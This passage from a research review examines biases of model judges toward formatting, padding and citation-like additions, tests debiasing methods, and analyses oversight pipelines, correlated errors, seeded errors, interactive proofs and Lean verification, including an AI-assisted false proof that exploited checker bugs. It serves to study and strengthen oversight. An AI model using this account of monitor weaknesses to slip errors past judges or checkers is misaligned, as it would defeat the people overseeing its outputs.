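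An answer can also be longer because it contains more content. Soumik's judges correctly preferred a complete answer to a shortened one nearly every time, but a regression that uses only word counts can't distinguish that preference from a preference for padding.

Dubois and colleagues report that the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that it helps with ranking models, but much weaker evidence that it helps with comparing a single pair of answers.

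### Changing how the judge reaches a verdict

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced the preference for Markdown the most. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's style score (+1 means always preferring Markdown) from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. Soumik's two human readers would score about +0.13, so both judges still favoured Markdown much more than the readers did.

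Judging each pair in both orders changed the Markdown scores by at most 0.06, which makes sense because it corrects for position, not style. A combined method used one prompt with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, judged each pair in both orders, and counted disagreements between the two verdicts as ties. It lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score from +0.40 to +0.35 and hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it raised Claude's to +0.73.

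The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the correct label. MT-Bench's labels record human preferences. In LLMBar, one response is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

| Judge | MT-Bench: basic prompt | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: basic prompt | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
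| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning didn't lower accuracy for any judge on either benchmark, and it helped Claude considerably, though Claude's gain on MT-Bench remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only one of Soumik's two statistical tests. The combined method did best on MT-Bench, but three judges lost 7 to 13 points with it on LLMBar. Ties probably explain much of this difference. Many of MT-Bench's human labels are ties, so a judge that declares more ties can match more labels, but in LLMBar one response is always better, so a tie is always wrong.

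The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 points but also slightly strengthened its preference for Markdown. Higher agreement is therefore poor evidence that a correction has removed a particular bias. The method also increased the preference for padding in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Soumik recommends standardising the formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it, but neither is among the nine methods. Converting both answers to plain prose would remove a preference for Markdown, but the judge could then no longer assess whether the layout helps people, who usually read the formatted version.

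### A preference for answers that look cited

The obvious remedy is to tell a judge to ignore a feature. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this on citations and found that such an instruction can have drawbacks.

The researchers built 200 pairs of answers from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source, and 200 from FinQA, whose questions require calculations from financial reports. Both answers in a pair had the same evidence and conclusion, but one also had citation-like additions such as source titles, citation markers and repeated source sentences. A third set had 1,000 HotpotQA pairs whose answers reached the same conclusion but differed naturally in how they displayed sources. Judges could choose either answer or call a tie.

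| Pairs | GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, citations added | 85.8% | 50.9% | 47.2% |
| FinQA, citations added | 83.5% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| HotpotQA, natural differences | 93.5% | 22.8% | 24.6% |

On the HotpotQA pairs with added citations, nearly all the other verdicts were ties, and no judge chose the plain answer more than 0.3% of the time. The natural pairs are less closely matched, but two annotators both considered the answers equivalent in 183 of 200 sampled pairs.

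Source labels seem to cause most of the preference. When Zhao and colleagues added only the labels, GPT-5.5 still chose the labelled answer 58.8% of the time, Claude 28.2% and DeepSeek 9.5%. When they added evidence text without labels, GPT-5.5 instead chose the plain answer 83.8% of the time.

Answers with extra words but no citations did even worse, with the judges choosing the shorter answer in 92% to 99.8% of comparisons. These three fairly recent judges don't reward length for its own sake, at least for this kind of padding.

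People might not call the cited pairs ties, though, because a source title tells a checker where to look even if it adds nothing to the answer. The annotators of the natural pairs decided whether the answers were equally correct, but nobody asked them which one they would rather check. The experiment shows that judges reward citations that add no new evidence, but it can't show that judges value those citations more than a human checker would.

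### How stricter instructions hide real differences

Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges increasingly strict instructions about citations. With the strictest instructions, the judges called a tie on at least 99.8% of the equivalent pairs.

To find out what harm the instructions did, the researchers made 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a necessary step. In one pair, both answers state that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. The plain answer gives evidence about a group called the Mascogos and explains their link to the Black Seminoles. The other has citations but leaves out the link. Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of the 100 pairs.

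The table shows how often each judge chose the plain, better-supported answer. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks cited | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
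| Ignore citation display, source labels and length unless they matter to the task | 99% | 91% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 97% |
| Judge correctness first, then use support to break ties | 99% | 71.5% | 79% | 90% | 43% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct | 2% | 11% | 15% | 25.5% | 52% |

Zhao and colleagues call this a loss of resolution, meaning that the judge can no longer separate answers that differ in quality. Ties are right when two answers are equivalent and reasonable when people can't choose between them either, but they are mistakes when people see a clear difference.

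The collapse in the last row isn't surprising, because that instruction told judges to disregard differences in supporting detail. The row above it is more worrying, because its instruction explicitly allowed judges to break a tie in favor of better support, and many still didn't. Under that instruction, Claude called 42 of the 100 pairs ties, but the annotators had judged only about five of those to be ties.

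An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because the three commercial judges still chose the right answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time. The loss affects comparisons between answers that reach the same conclusion but support it differently, and it matters a great deal to someone who has to check the reasoning.

A mild instruction seems to give most of the benefit with little downside. In another 100 pairs, where the plain answer was only slightly more specific and people usually saw a tie, GPT-5.5 with the basic prompt chose the less specific but cited answer 50.5% of the time. The warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited reduced the rate to zero for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek. In the pairs with a missing step, the same warning lowered the five judges' scores by at most three percentage points.

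In the first row of the table, where the judges had no warning, they chose the better-supported answer at least 99.5% of the time, even though the other answer had the citations. Displaying citations decided close comparisons but almost never made up for a missing step.

### Comparing stripped records

To remove the bias without losing resolution, Zhao and colleagues tested a procedure called TRACE, which has two steps:

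1. A model turns both answers into records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, citation markers and the number of sources.
2. The model compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

With this procedure, the five judges chose the better-supported answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons. On the equivalent HotpotQA pairs, the three commercial judges called a tie every time. TRACE also removed an effect of citations on rankings. GPT-5.5 had given 66.6 points to a system that gave complete answers without citations and 98.2 to one that gave complete answers with them. When it compared records instead, the two systems scored 83.0 and 83.2.

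The procedure costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single verdict, or about $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The model can also make mistakes when it fills in the records. A bigger doubt is that one of the fields is for recording missing support, which was the difference between the two answers in the test. Much of the judging may therefore have happened in the first step, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Answers that differ in ways the fields don't cover would be a harder test.

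Leaving source titles out of the record also has a drawback for human checkers, because the judge cannot reward a useful reference or penalise a broken one. Judges already overlooked broken references in the preference data from Hou and colleagues, and with TRACE they would always do so. A better version for human checkers would test whether each reference leads to a source that supports the claim, and include the result in the record.

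### Fitting a judge to a few human labels

Instead of deciding in advance which preferences are wrong, developers can collect some human verdicts and adjust the judge to match them. Maia Polo and colleagues did this with the rearranged form of their Bridge equation:

> human score = (judge's score − γ × feature) ÷ β

They fitted the equation to between 20 and 320 human labels and tested it on new answers. In the main test they left out the features, because a small sample gives poor estimates of so many effects. Without them, the fit only rescales the judge's scores and moves the cutoffs between verdicts.

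Calibration adjusts a judge's stated probabilities to match how often people agree with its verdicts. Suppose a judge is 97% sure of some verdicts, but people agree with only 75% of them. Leaving ties aside, the fitted adjustment would lower its confidence in those verdicts to 75%, and would lower 90% confidence to about 67%. This can correct overconfidence but not a preference for bold text, because the adjustment is the same whether or not an answer contains bold text.

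Averaged over six judges, the method was more accurate and better calibrated than the raw verdicts on both BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. Putting human-labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison. The largest gains came without the presentation features, so most of the improvement came from correcting how the judge used its scale. Adding the features could improve the predictions further, but by less.

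With features, the equation can correct for presentation using people's judgments as the standard. If a judge gives bold text more credit than people would, the equation removes only the excess. Unlike length control, it doesn't assume that the right amount of credit is zero.

A judge fitted to human labels copies whatever the labels measure. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people rated a model's explanation as more useful than the source article, though they accepted far more wrong answers when using the explanation. A judge fitted to those ratings would learn to rate the explanation higher, and more labels would only reinforce this. Votes from Chatbot Arena have the same limitation, since voters choose the answer they like and may not check it.

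The equation doesn't require preferences, though, and Maia Polo and colleagues note that the reference could be something other than individual human judgements. Developers could have people check answers with known errors, record whether each person reaches the right verdict within a time limit, and fit the judge to those results. Such labels cost more, because each takes several minutes of someone's attention and several people would need to check each text. If a few hundred labels were enough, many developers could still afford them.

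### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Giving a judge better criteria might correct it without withholding any information, but rubrics don't always help. In tests by Chen and colleagues, rubrics raised the judges' average agreement with experts from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 58% to 49% on the content of scientific surveys.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, learned their rubrics from examples of expert writing. They removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from a well-written research paper and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as writer and judge. When the judges compared the two sections directly, in both orders, they preferred the model's section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. The model's version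 scored higher every time under rubrics that GPT-5.6 had designed for each section.

The researchers then improved the prompt that generates the rubrics. In each round, they gave another model the current prompt, the score gap between human and model sections, and the cases where the model's section had scored higher. That model proposed a new prompt that would favour the human sections "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". Over seven rounds, the average score on papers held out for validation rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for model sections.

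The early rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims and results. They rewarded attempts to summarise the whole paper and marked down authors who had deliberately left something out. The later ones rewarded sections that kept to their purpose, with carefully chosen details and no wasted words. A reader would probably appreciate these qualities.

Li and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to score well on the learned rubrics. In blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, they preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, the result was 19 to 1. The differences are large, but the judgements are few and come from the people who developed the method.

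#### Legibility or resemblance to experts

The objective rewards any criterion that gives the human text a higher score than the model's. Such a criterion might describe something that helps readers, or just a habit of experts that doesn't appear in the model's text.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the rubrics measure quality. The gap between human papers and GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers with high-quality writing, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the gap should have been about the same for all three.

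Other results suggest that the rubrics measure resemblance. After one round of training, Li and colleagues learned a second set of rubrics by comparing human sections with those of the newly trained Qwen model. With the human sections' score set at 10, seven of nine other models scored higher on these rubrics, including GPT-5.6 at 11.5. Whether human writing appears better thus depends partly on which model the rubrics were trained to mark down. A rubric for general quality shouldn't rank experts above one strong model but below most others.

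The rubrics for stories also failed to detect a large change in sentence length. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human text and 13 in the untrained model's. Training on the rubrics raised the model's average to 27 words and its rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2. Adding a reward for matching simple features of the human text lowered the average to 20 words and left the rubric score at 8.2. Long sentences may suit some stories, but a judge that can't detect such a change is unlikely to be a reliable guide to legibility.

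Li and colleagues assume that the published section is better than the model's, but they didn't ask independent readers to compare the two. The direct judges may have been wrong, but preferring the model's section doesn't prove that they were. Some readers could well agree with them, since experts in Miletić and Falk's study found model-polished passages clearer.

Even if the expert sections are better, they may not be easier to check. An introduction without numerical results is pleasant to read but gives a checker less to compare with the rest of the paper. To test this, researchers could plant the same errors in sections from the trained and untrained models and see in which sections readers catch more of them.

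### Asking a judge how hard a text will be to check

The simplest approach would be to ask the judge how difficult a person will find a text. The closest evidence is on readability, and it isn't encouraging.

Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025), in *DETECT*, had three small language models rate 360 simplified versions of German news sentences for simplicity, preservation of meaning and fluency. Three native speakers with relevant expertise rated the same sentences. Agreement within each group is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

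| Quality | Correlation between models and people | Agreement among people | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Preservation of meaning | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The models were fairly good at recognising whether a sentence had kept its meaning, but poor at predicting how simple people would find it. People also disagreed with one another about simplicity, which limits how well any model could predict their ratings. But even if the disagreement within both groups were treated as random noise and corrected for, the correlation would rise only to about 0.43. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a sentence resembles a reference version, reached 0.42 without correction.

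The models also seemed to give much the same rating for simplicity, meaning and fluency. Their simplicity scores correlated at 0.82 with their meaning scores and at 0.94 with their fluency scores. People's scores for simplicity and meaning correlated at only 0.25, since a sentence can become simpler by losing part of its content. A model asked to rate difficulty might likewise rate the text's general quality instead.

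These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and sometimes misunderstood the German, so current judges could do much better. Single news sentences are also very different from a long answer that contains an error. The experts who rated Chen and colleagues' research reports scored readability, but the comparison with model judges used an overall score that combined readability with comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following.

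Even predicting readability ratings perfectly wouldn't be enough, because a text can be easy to read but hard to check. A more promising approach is to have a weaker model check the text and count the errors it finds. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, solutions that suited a small verifier also became easier for people to check, though only on school-level arithmetic. Researchers could compare the two approaches on texts that people have already checked under a time limit, to see whether a judge's ratings or a weaker model's mistakes better predict which errors people miss.

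## Arranging checks by models and people

Even a corrected judge keeps some preferences. How much harm they do can depend on where the judge is placed in an oversight pipeline, the series of checks an output passes before anyone uses it.

### Three arrangements

In a filter, the judge evaluates every answer and people check only the ones it accepts. This loses some sound but hedged answers. It also lets through wrong answers written in a style the judge scores highly, so people have to look for errors among texts that all look good.

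A judge and a person can instead each check every answer without seeing the other's verdict. The judge's preferences then don't affect which answers the person reads. But both read the same text, and if the same confident sentence persuades both, the second check adds little. This arrangement also takes the most human time, because people read even the answers a filter would have removed.

A model can also choose which of several drafts a person sees, or rewrite the draft before the person sees it. Presentation has the most influence here, because the model's preference decides which version the person checks. Someone who sees only that version can't compare it with the alternatives.

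Pipelines can combine these arrangements. A coding tool might write five versions of a change, pick one, discard it if it looks faulty, and otherwise show it to a developer.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a model judge catches 50 of them. People then check the remaining answers. They catch 80% of the errors in plain versions of the answers and 60% in polished versions.

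> errors that pass = errors the judge missed × share of those that people miss

If people miss 20% of errors in plain versions and 40% in polished ones, they miss 10 of 50 errors when they see only plain versions. If the judge selects the polished version 80% of the time, people miss 36% of the errors (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 18 of 50.

This assumes that the errors the judge misses are no harder for people to catch than the ones it catches. If they are harder, and the two rates fall to 60% and 40%, 28 errors pass.

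| People catch in plain versions | People catch in polished versions | Polished versions shown | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0% | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 18 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | 28 |
| 60% | 80% | 0% | 20 |
| 60% | 80% | 80% | 12 |

The worst case lets through 18 more errors than the best. The judge's preference for polish accounts for 8 of them, and the difficulty of the errors it misses accounts for the other 10. In the last two rows, the polished version is easier to check, so the judge's preference reduces the errors that pass from 20 to 12. Whether the preference does harm therefore depends on which version people check better, and hardly anyone has measured that for the features judges favour.

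A gap of 20 points is plausible. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, by the earlier estimate, people caught about 81% of wrong answers when they were given passages from the source and about 40% when they were given a model's explanation, though the two kinds of support differed in much more than polish.

The example leaves out right answers that the judge rejects. If the judge rejected 5% of the 900 right answers, it would discard 45, nearly as many as the wrong answers it caught.

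### When judges and people miss the same errors

The most damaging assumption in the example is that people struggle with the errors the judge misses. There is little direct evidence on this. In Kirchner and colleagues' pilot, people seemed to get worse at spotting wrong solutions as training made those solutions better at fooling a small verifier, which suggests that people and models miss some of the same errors.

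Models certainly share errors with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares nine model judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

> effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

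For nine judges, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2.

Using better models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and only small gains from combining them in sequence. Some of those shared errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed, which made the label doubtful.

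A second model judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than its accuracy alone suggests. A human checker may add more protection, but none of these studies measures how often model judges and people make the same errors on the same texts.

Independent checking does at least produce data on the overlap, though the data can mislead. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches, and the same method can estimate the total number of errors. Suppose the judge catches 50 errors, people catch 80 and both catch 40:

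> estimated total = 50 × 80 ÷ 40 = 100

That is correct if the two checks are independent. Now suppose people still catch 80 errors overall, but only 60% of the errors the judge misses. They then catch 30 of the 50 errors the judge misses and all 50 that it catches, so 50 errors appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 50 × 80 ÷ 50 = 80, which is the number of errors the two checks have already found, so a developer would conclude that no errors were left when 20 were.

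### Separate versions for models and people

If models and people check different presentations well, a developer could give each its own version of an answer. Kim and Lee trained a translator that did something like this for a verifier, but a translation counted as faithful whenever it kept the solver's final answer, even if it replaced the reasoning completely.

A model can correct an argument while translating it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked it to write the same argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who used the Lean proof to check the written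 one would have approved a faulty proof.

The same could happen with the sales report. A model preparing a version for the judge might divide by 80 instead of 100, so the judge would approve a rise of 25% while the manager would still read 20%.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean code published alongside it. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong, and a weaker estimate may be enough for the final theorem. But although the Lean check establishes the theorem, it doesn't verify the paper's written argument.

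They also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no program can solve in every case. Someone can still check a particular pair of versions, and a developer who creates two versions has to plan to compare them.

Building both versions from one structured record should make them easier to compare. Zhou and colleagues built their four layouts this way. One model tagged the facts, steps, formulas and calculations in each solution, and another then combined the tags with a fixed template for each layout. A program could compare the tagged numbers across versions, although it would probably miss a change of emphasis.

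### Hiding presentation from the judge

Developers can also strip or standardise the presentation before the judge reads an answer. Zhao and colleagues removed a preference for citations by using stripped records, but this cost more than five times as much as a single verdict.

Hiding the polish from the judge keeps it from affecting the choice of answer but does less to help the person who reads that answer. In the illustrative example, a judge that couldn't see the polish would pick each version about half the time. People would then miss 30% of the remaining errors, so 15 errors would get through instead of 18. To reduce that number to 10, the developer has to show people the plain version whichever one the judge picked.

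That change takes little effort and separates choosing the best answer from choosing how to present it. But the developer has to know which presentation helps people check answers best, and neither the judge's scores nor people's stated preferences can show this.

### Random samples

People who review only the answers a judge accepts can't find the ones it wrongly rejects. A random sample drawn before judging would include both answers the judge accepts and answers it rejects, and would show people what unfiltered answers look like.

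Such samples must be large when errors are rare. In the example, between 10 and 28 wrong answers remain among more than 900 that pass both checks. A sample of 100 would contain between one and three of them, far too few to tell the best case from the worst. The people checking the sample would also miss errors at their usual rate unless they had more time or better tools than in the ordinary check.

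Checking a sample of rejected answers may be much more informative for the same effort. If the judge rejects 50 wrong answers and 45 right ones, 20 rejected answers drawn at random would include about nine or ten right ones. Even this small check would show that the judge was rejecting many right answers, and if most of those were hedged, it would suggest that hedging was the cause.

### Seeded errors

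A developer can measure how many errors people miss by planting errors and counting the ones they find. Alharbi did this with model reviewers, and similar errors would work well in tests on people because each one contradicts something else in the paper, so it is clearly an error. One kind changes "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods" and leaves the results alone. This tests whether readers compare confident wording with the evidence.

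An experiment could measure the detection rates that had to be assumed in the illustrative example. It would plant the same errors in plain and polished versions and give the versions to different people. With 100 verdicts on each version, a true gap of 20 percentage points in detection rates would be about three times its standard error, so the test would usually detect it. The test would need more verdicts if they all came from a few people, because people differ in how well they check.

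The developer could also have the judge check the seeded answers first. If people then catch a smaller share of the errors the judge missed than of those it caught, people and the judge tend to miss the same errors.

How often errors appear also affects the result. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nine out of ten solutions contained an error, so students had good reason to keep looking. Someone who meets one wrong answer in twenty may be much less alert. Seeding errors at that rate would be more realistic, but people would have to read 2,000 answers to give 100 verdicts on ones with seeded errors. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than those that survive training against a judge. Someone has to remove the seeded errors before anyone uses the answers.

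### Checking a claim through questions

In all of these designs, the person reads a finished answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead describes a procedure in which the person asks for one detail at a time and checks each one, without needing to know how the model works internally.

Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. For each check, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed.

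The guarantee depends on two numbers. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Then:

> chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Multiplying these limits over several checks gives a limit on the chance that a false claim passes them all. The person accepts the claim once that limit falls to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. If *q* and *c* are right, the limit holds however cleverly the model answers.

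Presentation affects *c*. The limit has to cover a model whose replies are accurate but laid out so that they are harder to check. If *q* is 0.5, a person with a *c* of 0.8 needs six passed checks to bring the risk below 5%. If polish lowers *c* to 0.6, the same person needs nine. An experiment's average success rate isn't enough to establish *c*, because the limit must hold at every point in the conversation.

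The claim must also be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout. If it is true, the model has to supply usable evidence, and the person needs time for all the checks. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but adds another chance that someone will mistakenly reject a true one.

Splitting up the work can be worthwhile despite this drawback. In one example, a person checks whether a model has multiplied two matrices correctly. Repeating the multiplication is exact but long, and the example assumes that the person gets it wrong about 6% of the time. Freivalds' check is much shorter because it multiplies by a random vector instead, but a wrong product can pass up to half the time. Five such checks limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while a right product still passes at least 91% of the time. This advantage depends on assumed figures for mental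 effort, though. If repeating the multiplication were half as demanding, its risk would fall to about 3.4%.

Random checks work less well for the schedule. With 100 requirements and a *c* of 0.9, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% level, but has a budget of only 20. Going through the whole list twice would be better than drawing at random, since it would take 200 checks and, with the same *c*, miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks work well when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim, as in Freivalds' check.

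The most useful idea for an oversight pipeline is to reserve part of each round for a check the model can't influence, because a model's replies can steer the person's next question away from a problem. If the person draws from the full list with a fixed probability and follows up suspicions the rest of the time, the guarantee still holds, although evidence builds up more slowly. This result is the closest theoretical support for showing people some answers that the judge didn't select.

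Nobody has tested whether people can carry out the procedure reliably. The paper's simulations used a second model in place of the person and didn't include the prescribed random checks. The procedure also depends on the checker understanding the subject, since otherwise it can judge little except how the argument sounds. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, and 67% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

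### A checker that wording cannot persuade

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It applies the same rules to ugly and elegant proofs, so confident wording doesn't help a proof pass.

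People then still need to check the theorem's statement, but not every step of the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

An expert can spot that in two lines, but it is much harder when a statement rests on long definitions. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, which are among the most complicated. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never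 claimed that it did, but a reader who sees Lean code with a paper could easily assume so.

The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of an independent checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited a different bug in each. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

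*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes several more checkers that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has its own consistency proof. Its creator, Breitner, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Developers can fix such a bug and recheck old proofs, but a judge's preference for confident prose is far harder to correct in this way.

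Most outputs have no formal statement to check. A program could redo the division in the sales report, but a reader would still have to decide whether the growth was "strong".

### Reading the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper.

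The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a short statement of the hypothesis. Experts had vetted this statement and its definitions, and programs checked the rest. Volunteers put the statement in its own file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that Lean's kernel rejected none of them.

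This left mathematicians certain of a theorem that they couldn't explain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that nobody has read the code through, and quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new results by how "digested" they were and puts this one last. A written version would have run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), so it wouldn't have helped much.

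De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That is reasonable to want from mathematics, but it is separate from whether the theorem is true. For oversight, the case shows that people can rely on a result without following the argument, as long as they understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checker.

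Formal checking also makes it safer to produce separate versions. Five days after the release, Anthropic published a "readable edition" made with Claude. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that at 478,000 lines it was 29 times shorter than the version volunteers had already trimmed, but still doesn't find it elegant. Anyone can run the checkers on the new edition to confirm that it proves the same statement, without comparing the two line by line.

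Formal checking doesn't cover accounts written in ordinary language. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright. A mistake in the guide wouldn't affect the Lean proof, but Lean wouldn't detect it.

Even when people can read a text, they may not have checked it. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Unlike a judge's overall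 score, a reported problem with a particular step gives a person something definite to check.
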